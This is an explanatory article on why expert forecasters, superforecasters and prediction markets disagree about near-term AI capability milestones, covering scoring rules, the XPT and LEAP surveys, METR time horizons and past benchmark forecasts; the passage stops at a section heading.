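# Why expert forecasters disagree about short-term AI capability milestones

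## What is being forecast, by whom, and how is a forecast scored?

In 2022, a group of superforecasters, generalists who had been accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A group of domain experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

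Both groups had four months and a reward for accuracy, yet their forecasts differed by almost a factor of four. Gaps like this are common throughout the history of AI forecasting. To understand them, a reader needs to know what questions the forecasters answered, what incentives they had, and how forecasts are scored.

A short-term milestone is a named AI result with a date a few months or years away. It can be a medal, the solution of a known open problem, or a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) asked for the highest accuracy that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. A later round of the same survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters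 Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

Each such question comes with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no, or what its value is. These rules can be pedantic. Kalshi's *Prediction Markets 101*, a guide for traders on that exchange, describes a market on whether the US president will say "immigrant" at his next press conference, where the rules might count "immigrants" but not "immigration".

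Broader targets are harder to define. Forecasting platforms ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people do. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the platforms have to choose a narrower target they can check, and that this target is usually easier to reach, which probably makes their dates earlier than those from expert surveys. A named milestone avoids most of that problem, but reaching it settles little else, because the question resolves the first time some system achieves it, whether or not anyone then uses the system for work.

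### Tournaments, surveys and markets

Nearly all the evidence on who forecasts AI well comes from tournaments, expert surveys and prediction markets. These differ in who takes part, what participants gain from being right, and whether they revise earlier forecasts.

In a tournament, a closed group answers a fixed list of questions over a fixed period, and the organisers score the answers as outcomes come in. The Olympiad figures come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts worked through 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other threats. The organisers chose the domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, while most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The XPT rewarded both accuracy and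 written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The 2.3% therefore dates from that autumn, and the tournament does not show what the same people would have forecast in June 2025.

Expert surveys go to people with credentials in the field. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, sends out five or six questions about once a month. By November 2025, 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy had completed at least one survey. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts get up to $2,000 a year for taking part and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy and well-argued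 rationales. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Murphy and colleagues offered prizes for accuracy. They note that much earlier work, including the large surveys of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, paid people the same however their forecasts turned out. They also checked for self-selection, a concern in any survey. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the overall results.

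Survey forecasts go stale, though. LEAP's panellists can edit an answer only during a short window after each survey opens, and the institute plans to repeat its recurring questions once a year. It first put an earlier question to the panel again in the eighth round, in 2026. Other surveys start afresh every year, such as the online one run by the AI Digest, whose 2025 round is the subject of Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

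Traders in a prediction market don't have to state a probability. On the real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, they buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* gives the example of a "Yes" contract at 70 cents and a "No" contract at 30. The two buyers together put up the dollar that one of them will collect, and the exchange interprets the price as a 70% chance. A trader who thinks the true chance is 80% expects to make ten cents on each "Yes" contract, before fees, and buying it pushes the price up. Polymarket works the same way and lets traders sell before the outcome is known, to take a profit or limit a loss.

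Prices can therefore move within minutes of a new model's release, without anyone sending out a survey. But Kalshi's guide warns that a change in the likelihood of an event may not show up in the price, and a trader can exit a position only if somebody else will take the other side. Traders cannot use money elsewhere while it is in a contract, so questions that resolve years away attract less of it. Sarma and colleagues add that people with a stake in AI companies may have reasons to deliberately move a price, which is easiest where few others are trading.

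Manifold runs the same kind of market with play money. Every user starts with 500 units of "mana", which nobody can turn into cash, and traders compete for prestige. Any user can open a market and write its resolution criteria, so Manifold has questions that a real-money exchange would never list, some with very loose rules.

Metaculus users state their probabilities directly instead of trading, although the site is often listed among prediction markets. *Predicting the future with the power of the Internet* describes this difference between the two kinds of site. Metaculus then publishes a "Community Prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Users mostly compete for places on a leaderboard, though some question series carry cash prizes. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast stands until its author changes it, and the score averages over the whole time the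 question was open, so a forgotten forecast keeps affecting the user's score. This gives users a decent incentive to keep forecasts current, but does not guarantee that they will.

When experts forecast 20% and a prediction market's price implies 35%, the expert forecasts may date from last summer and the market price from this morning. Some of the gap may be due only to news that came out in between.

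### Medians, intervals and calibration

Groups usually report the median forecast, which has half of the forecasts above it and half below. A few extreme answers hardly affect the median, but it doesn't show how much the group disagrees. In LEAP's first round, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the experts expected 60% or less and nearly a quarter expected at least 90%.

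When the answer to a question is a number, LEAP asks for three estimates, because a single one doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. The forecaster thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below the 25th percentile, an even chance of falling below the 50th, and a one-in-four chance of exceeding the 75th. At the 25th percentile, a forecast that turns out too high is penalized three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. At the 75th percentile, the forecast that is too low gets the larger penalty, by the same ratio.

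An 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of a forecast. A forecaster who gives 40% to 70% as an 80% interval for a benchmark score thinks there is an 80% chance that the score will fall in that range. If, over many forecasts, only half of the results fall inside the forecaster's 80% intervals, the intervals are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident. If nearly all the misses are above the intervals, the forecaster has also been expecting too little progress.

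Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. Good forecasting requires calibration, but a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing which events will happen. If one in ten of a set of milestones arrives on time, someone who gives each of them 10% is perfectly calibrated. A good score must therefore also reward giving higher probabilities to the milestones that do arrive on time.

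### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero if that probability was 100% and negative otherwise, so higher scores are better. Base-2 logarithms give the score in bits. Metaculus uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

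Suppose two people forecast the same milestone, one at 5% and the other at 20%.

| Stated chance | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | −4.32 bits | −0.07 bits |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −2.32 bits | −0.32 bits |

It happens. Both get poor scores, as they should, having both called it unlikely. The Brier scores are 0.90 and 0.64, and the log score puts the two exactly two bits apart, because 20% is four times 5% and each bit is a factor of two. (The two Olympiad forecasts lie about 1.9 bits apart.)

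The Brier and log scores treat very small probabilities differently. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.998, which is almost the same. Their log scores differ by more than three bits, and a forecast of exactly 0% gets an infinite penalty, which is why Metaculus does not let users go below 0.1%. Some AI milestones have happened after careful people gave them a chance of a few per cent, so how bad a miss looks depends partly on which score the organisers picked.

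Both are "proper" scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting what she believes. If she believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*.

Some scoring rules fail this test. One example is a rule that scores people by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Metaculus illustrates the problem with rolling a six on a fair die. Someone who knows that the chance is about 17% would average 0.72 by forecasting 17% and 0.80 by forecasting 5%, so the rule rewards people for giving more extreme forecasts than they believe.

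Witkowski (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, traces proper scoring to meteorologists of the 1950s, who wanted both to encourage honest forecasts and to compare forecasters. Proper scoring makes honesty the best strategy when forecasters' pay rises in step with their scores. A large prize for first place weakens this incentive, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, because a contestant who only cares about winning may do better with a bold forecast than with an honest one.

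Raw scores on different questions are also hard to compare. Even an honest forecaster who knows the true probability *q* should expect a score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 for a coin flip but under 0.05 for a 5% event. Someone who answers only easy questions will therefore tend to look better than an equally skilled forecaster who answers hard ones. LEAP's organisers adjust for difficulty before awarding prizes, and Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by how they did against other people on the same question.

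### How much one surprise can show

A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance is not necessarily bad just because the event happens, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. The outcome is still some evidence against the forecast. It was four times as likely if the right chance was 20% as if it was 5%, so a reader who began undecided between forecasters who said 5% and 20% should now favour the one who said 20% by four to one.

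That lead shrinks each time the two forecasters give 5% and 20% to another milestone and it fails to arrive, because the one who said 5% scores slightly better. It takes seven such questions to cancel the one surprise exactly on the Brier score, and about eight on the log score.

A score on a single question is a poor guide to who forecasts better. Suppose the true probability of a milestone is 20%. Four times in five it does not arrive, and a forecaster who said 5% scores better than one who said 20%. Over twenty such questions, the 5% forecaster still comes out ahead about one time in five. Over a hundred, this falls to about one in forty on the Brier score. Metaculus tells its users that scores on individual questions are "not very informative".

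Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the questions are independent, and AI questions often are not. One strong model can raise the record on several benchmarks in the same month, and a forecaster who did not anticipate that model will miss on all of them, which is closer to one mistake than several. For this reason, Metaculus typically changes the weight of highly correlated tournament questions. There seems to be no settled way to count how many independent tests a set of AI questions provides.

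The questions resolve slowly. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's review, only 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes, and many of those had nothing to do with AI. With so few results, other information about a forecaster is still useful. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* followed people through forecasting competitions and found that psychological measures helped predict who would do well when track records were short. Past accuracy became the stronger guide only as results accumulated. Forecasters do not yet have much of a track record on AI, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

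## How far apart are the forecasters?

Few AI questions have resolved, but open forecasts can still be compared. LEAP is the best source for this because its panellists answer the same question in the same few weeks, with the same resolution criteria. This avoids most of the distortion that outdated forecasts cause when a survey is compared with a market.

### Who answers, and when

Murphy and colleagues aimed to recruit the people a policymaker would be likely to consult about AI. They drew on lists of highly cited authors, conference papers, AI company staff and think-tank researchers. The 339 experts at launch were 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Just over half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

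Of the about 4,000 people on the lists, 280 completed a survey. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. The organisers gave more weight to the company staff who did answer, but weighting can't recover the opinions of those who didn't. Panellists also dropped out between waves. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, though by only 4% between the second and the third.

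Before forecasting, panellists see some background and, where one exists, a historical baseline, which can be wrong. For example, the organisers told the panel that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, but the figure is about 4.1% in a later version of the underlying study. An error like that probably shifts everyone's forecasts in the same direction, so it would not show up as disagreement.

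The organisers completed eight surveys in about eleven months. The first, in the summer of 2025, covered AI progress in general. The second covered AI in science and included a question about the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered it between 18 August and 15 September. The third covered adoption and social effects. The fourth, from 20 November to 20 December, covered AI research and development, and the eighth, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, returned to capabilities. Later waves moved away from milestones. The ninth, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes and cybercrime, and the tenth covered health and wealth.

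### Fifteen programming problems

The fourth wave included a question on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, around the start of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. This was more than double the median forecast for 2026 and matched the forecast for 2030 about five years early.

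A quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure. The institute hopes to use questions like this one to find its most accurate panellists and then see what they believe about other topics.

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points and the median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems solved. When the survey went out, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, but only two of those were problems that none of the four had solved. The reader concluded that AI in general had improved less than one would think from the headline score.

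That seems fair as a point about AI, but the forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the best score of any one model. It does make the miss weaker evidence about the forecasters, since one or two lucky problems can move a score on such a short test by 7 or 13 points.

### Agreement about 2026, disagreement about 2030

The eighth wave included two questions about METR's 80% time horizon, a measure that *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR hires skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs a model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 80% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses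 80%. It is always shorter than the model's 50% horizon because models fail more often on longer tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and for the year in which a model would first reach eight hours. When the survey opened, the longest on record was 1.5 hours. The table gives each group's median answers and the doubling times they imply, calculated to the end of the year in each case.

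| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year of an eight-hour horizon | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time until end of 2026 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Implied doubling time after that | 39 months | 20 months | 93 months |

The groups' forecasts for 2026 are nearly the same. All three medians have the horizon doubling every seven or eight months until December, and at that pace it would pass eight hours in late 2027. But none of the medians for the eight-hour question falls in that year. The experts' median is three years later and the public's is ten years later. The groups differ in how sharply they expect the trend to slow down.

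Some of this may be an artifact of the survey. The two medians may come from different people, and panellists who answered both questions in a few minutes might not have checked that their answers were consistent. But if a forecaster has thought both answers through and her medians are still 3.4 hours for December and 2030 for reaching eight hours, she expects growth to become several times slower and should have a reason for that.

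On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was twice the baseline that panellists had seen. It was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts' median.

The 18 minutes don't mean much, because the measure is not that precise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR counts only successful human attempts for most tasks, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A rise of 28% would put the May figure at about four hours, above all three medians. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The measure is therefore poor for distinguishing a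 3-hour horizon from a 3.5-hour one, but much better for estimating how fast the horizon grows, which is what the forecasters disagree about.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives no obvious reason to expect a slowdown between horizons of 1.5 and 8 hours, although it might seem to favour the slower forecasts. Fithian re-estimated the 50% horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that equal multiples of human time are equally hard for an AI. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone who extended the growth of the early years would therefore have expected too much later on. But difficulty rises fairly steadily with each multiple of time outside the 2-to-30-minute range, including from 1.5 to 8 hours.

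A more practical problem is that it may not be possible to tell when a model reaches the eight-hour milestone. On the day it published the Mythos Preview result, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model with an 80% horizon of eight hours could easily have a 50% horizon above 16 hours. METR also doesn't measure every model, and in May it still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the record depends partly on what its staff have time to test. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

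### Separating disagreement from doubt

Two experts can give different medians and still have ranges that overlap almost completely. Murphy and colleagues used the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, to find out how much of the spread is disagreement. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.

They began by fitting a probability distribution to the three estimates that each expert gave on a question. Every expert then has a central estimate and a variance, which is large if she is unsure. Averaging those variances over all the experts gives the uncertainty within individuals. The variance of the central estimates gives the disagreement between individuals. The two add up to the variance of the pooled distribution, the one that results from mixing all the experts' distributions together:

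total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the central estimates

Suppose two experts forecast a benchmark score. One centres on 30% and the other on 50%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the average variance within their forecasts is 100. Their central estimates each lie 10 points from the mean of 40%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from the experts' individual uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

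If both experts become more certain, with standard deviations of 5 points, the average individual variance drops to 25 and the total to 125. Disagreement then makes up 80% of the total, although neither expert's central estimate has changed. The split therefore measures disagreement relative to the experts' own uncertainty, not how many points apart they are.

Across all the questions where experts could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. In their worked example, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. The pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 points, with 53% of the variance coming from individual uncertainty.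 This implies a standard deviation of about 16 points around a typical expert's own estimate and about 15 points between experts' estimates.

For the end of 2025, only months away when the forecasters answered, the standard deviation was 5.7 points and individual uncertainty accounted for 65%. So disagreement between forecasters grew faster than their individual uncertainty as the date moved further off.

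A panel whose members disagree with each other as much as each doubts their own estimate is probably overconfident. In the first version of the example, if the score turns out to be 40%, both experts miss by 10 points, in line with their standard deviations. If it turns out to be 60%, they miss by 30 and 10, and the average squared miss is 500, five times the variance they stated. In general, the average squared miss equals the variance between the central estimates plus the squared miss of the group's mean. With an even split, the variance between the estimates already equals the stated variance, so the experts' ranges are wide enough only if the group's mean lands almost exactly on the outcome, which it won't do over many questions. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts, with a median less than half of the eventual score, show how far off the centre of a group can be.

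The exact percentages warrant some caution because it is hard to infer the extremes of a person's beliefs from three estimates, and those extremes strongly affect the variance. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the shape of the distribution they fitted, especially in the tails.

### Profession explains little

LEAP offers little evidence that forecasters disagree along professional lines. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, not much more than chance would produce. The groups are small and forecasts vary widely within each, so the researchers could have missed a modest gap, but they would probably have found a large one.

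Experts and the public differ more. On FrontierMath, the median member of the public expected a score of 50% by 2030, 25 points lower than the median expert did. Even so, the two groups' forecasts overlap heavily. A randomly chosen expert would have predicted faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time.

In the first three waves, superforecasters forecast significantly less progress than experts on 26% of the comparable questions and significantly more on 4%. The two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly on the rest. By spring 2026 the order had reversed on at least one question, with the superforecasters' median date for the eight-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts'.

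In February 2026, the institute published its fifth wave, which included a question on when AI would outdo superforecasters at forecasting. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from Good Judgment, the company that recruits the superforecasters, objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for their answers and that the institute's post left out nuance from the full report.

The LEAP panel includes few people from the top AI companies, where some of the most confident forecasters work. Leaders of those companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most of the panel rejected dates that early. LEAP therefore can't show how widely the companies' employees share their leaders' view.

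### The same people, nine months later

The question that the eighth wave repeated from the first is about 2040, so it isn't a short-term milestone, but the answers show how the same people changed their minds during a period of fast progress. The question uses forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panellists divided their probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each of them.

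The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81.

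Some individual answers changed more than these averages, in both directions. About three-quarters of the panellists stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level. All of them could follow the same news during the nine months between the two answers. Some of the change is probably noise, since people asked twice about a distant year seldom give the same answer. The institute could have measured that noise by repeating the question after a few days, but it did not.

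## Do superforecasters or AI specialists predict AI milestones better?

LEAP can't yet show which group forecasts AI better. The two groups don't always disagree in the same direction, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 wave, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on one question. Older contests and surveys are a better test because more of their questions have resolved. In those, AI specialists did better than superforecasters on benchmark questions, but their lead comes from a handful of results and disappears when the questions cover other subjects too.

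### What AI researchers expected in 2016

The oldest record, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), covers only specialists. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Among other things, they asked machine learning researchers to estimate when AI would manage each of 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a song that reaches the Top 40.

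In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and her co-authors discussed whether such estimates can be trusted. A long study of political experts had found their predictions less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. The survey's organisers hoped AI researchers would do better, because AI performance in areas such as games and computer vision had improved at a regular pace, even though single breakthroughs are hard to foresee. They also pointed out that the researchers expected AI to perform many of the tasks in the survey within ten years, so the accuracy of those forecasts could eventually be checked.

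Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, ran that test six and a half years after the survey. For each task, the surveyed researchers had estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore counted a task as feasible if some AI had publicly done it by February 2023. He compared these results with the median forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, to allow for the lab's year of work.

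He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and that the researchers had expected about 9. Some cases were a matter of opinion, so he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. The researchers were less accurate about particular tasks. Text generation and coding advanced faster than they had expected, while game playing and robotics advanced more slowly. Their total was close because these errors roughly cancelled.

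Levermore first gave the median researcher a Brier score of 0.19, then raised it to 0.21 in a corrected version after changing his mind about two tasks, one of them involving the video game StarCraft. A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, but someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would arrive could have matched it by giving every task 31%. The researchers did well to get the overall pace right, since nobody could look it up in 2016, but their opinions about which tasks would come first added very little.

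The researchers did know something about the order of the tasks. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened from 0.19 to 0.31. He shuffled them only once, and the comparison is harsh because shuffling moves confident forecasts to the wrong tasks without making them less confident. The researchers seem to have known little more about the order than they needed to offset the risk of making confident forecasts.

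Levermore also tested shifting all the forecasts later or earlier. The researchers would have scored 0.25 if they had expected every task to take 1.2 times as long, and 0.21 if they had expected every task 1.2 times sooner, so leaning towards faster progress would have given them a better score than leaning towards slower progress. These figures predate his correction, and his method was coarse. If the median answers were a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten, he counted the forecast as 10% at five and a half years, which makes the researchers' forecasts look slower than they were.

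*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, including the Top 40 song and an AI that can assemble any LEGO set. AI Impacts asked researchers the same 32 questions again in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between those two surveys the expected date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, or one year earlier on average. Since about a year had also passed, the average task seemed about two years closer than it had in 2022.

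### A contest on four benchmarks

The surveys of researchers included no generalists for comparison. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from generalists through a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions (Steinhardt 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). Participants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

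MATH consists of competition math problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The other two benchmarks tested video recognition and how well image classifiers handle images altered to fool them.

The Hypermind crowd expected the best score on MATH, then 6.9%, to reach 12.7% by June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, whose own group had created MATH, was startled by the 52% forecast and wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. His doctoral student Alexander Wei recalled forecasting 30% for July 2025 and thinking everyone else was too optimistic, in a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

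These are the crowd's forecasts for June 2022 and the actual results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The MATH record had nearly reached the crowd's forecast for 2025 three years early, and was already 20 points above Wei's.

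The size of the MATH miss was partly due to luck. Google published its 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If it had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's 2022 forecast would have been slightly too optimistic. The crowd's 2023 forecast would have been badly wrong either way.

Low pay and a restrictive interface may partly explain the crowd's errors. Sixty to seventy people shared the prize money, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which probably made some forecasts too narrow. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using software that allowed any distribution. Even with higher pay and no such limit, Samotsvety put the score reached in June 2022 at about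 the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

Specialists probably did even worse in this first round, though the evidence is informal. Steinhardt had not written down a full forecast, but he had publicly called the crowd's numbers surprisingly high. He thought the typical machine learning researcher expected slower progress than he did, which would make that researcher's forecasts even less accurate. He also remembered someone telling his group that the MATH dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

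Wei's case shows that a forecaster can work very closely on AI and still underestimate its progress. In his first week at OpenAI, a colleague asked him when a model would reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. He thought 2025 was "really unlikely", he says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. He went on to lead the small team whose model reached that standard in 2025.

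### The specialists improve

Steinhardt joined the second round himself. On 17 July 2022, he published forecasts for MATH and MMLU on 30 June 2023, along with his reasons. MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, from OpenAI's GPT-4, was at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, but both results were well within the range he expected.

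The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were very similar to Steinhardt's but slightly more optimistic, and he judged that they had done slightly better. Hypermind's forecasts closed four weeks later, so its participants had more information. They predicted the MATH result well, with a narrower range that contained it, but the MMLU score was again far outside their distribution.

Steinhardt had said beforehand that Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU, 72.5%, was too low. Two recent models, Minerva and Chinchilla, each had improvements the other lacked, and he estimated that just combining them would give about 74.2%. A generalist could have made the same calculation, but would have needed to know that both methods existed and that nobody had yet combined them.

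He got a good result despite not foreseeing everything. For example, he expected larger models to score higher on MATH but forgot that developers usually also train larger models on more data, which raises scores further.

Steinhardt suspected that the specialists did so much better than a year earlier partly because he had collected their opinions differently. In the first round he relied on hallway conversations. In the second, specialists gave numerical forecasts with a small reward for accuracy, and those willing to do this may have been better forecasters to begin with. He also thought that practice at calibration helped. His median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was almost the same as that of the AI experts in the XPT (80.7% against 80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He attributed the difference to novices not realising how wide such a range has to be.

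Private information may also have helped the specialists. A reader who took part in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest commented that he stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public. Others who knew it may have forecast anyway. If so, part of the specialists' advantage came from access to the labs, which wouldn't help them forecast each lab's model after next.

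Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and last the Hypermind crowd. The placement of the two XPT groups was provisional because they had forecast 2024 results that weren't in yet, so he used Metaculus's latest forecast instead. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. For MATH the chances were 25% and 15%. For a well-calibrated forecaster, each of these chances would be about 5%.

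Metaculus's first place doesn't seem to be a general rule. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. Most of the questions came due before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Despite prize money, the forecasters only narrowly beat chance and did worse on numerical questions than Metaculus users normally do. The review found no clear pattern behind the biggest misses, and no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made for the coming year.

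### Both groups on the same questions

The XPT is the only one of these early records in which superforecasters and experts formally forecast the same AI results. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. For four of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened. (QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long texts.)

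| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, and the experts gave more than twice the superforecasters' probability each time.

The experts may have outperformed the superforecasters partly because they followed AI news more closely. In the XPT's early stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, at about the time Google announced that it had already reached 50.3%. Steinhardt concluded that they had missed the announcement, perhaps because they ran out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard of it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts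 by the final stage in October, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The superforecasters' final probability for the MATH result was still less than half the experts'.

### Why four questions count for little more than one

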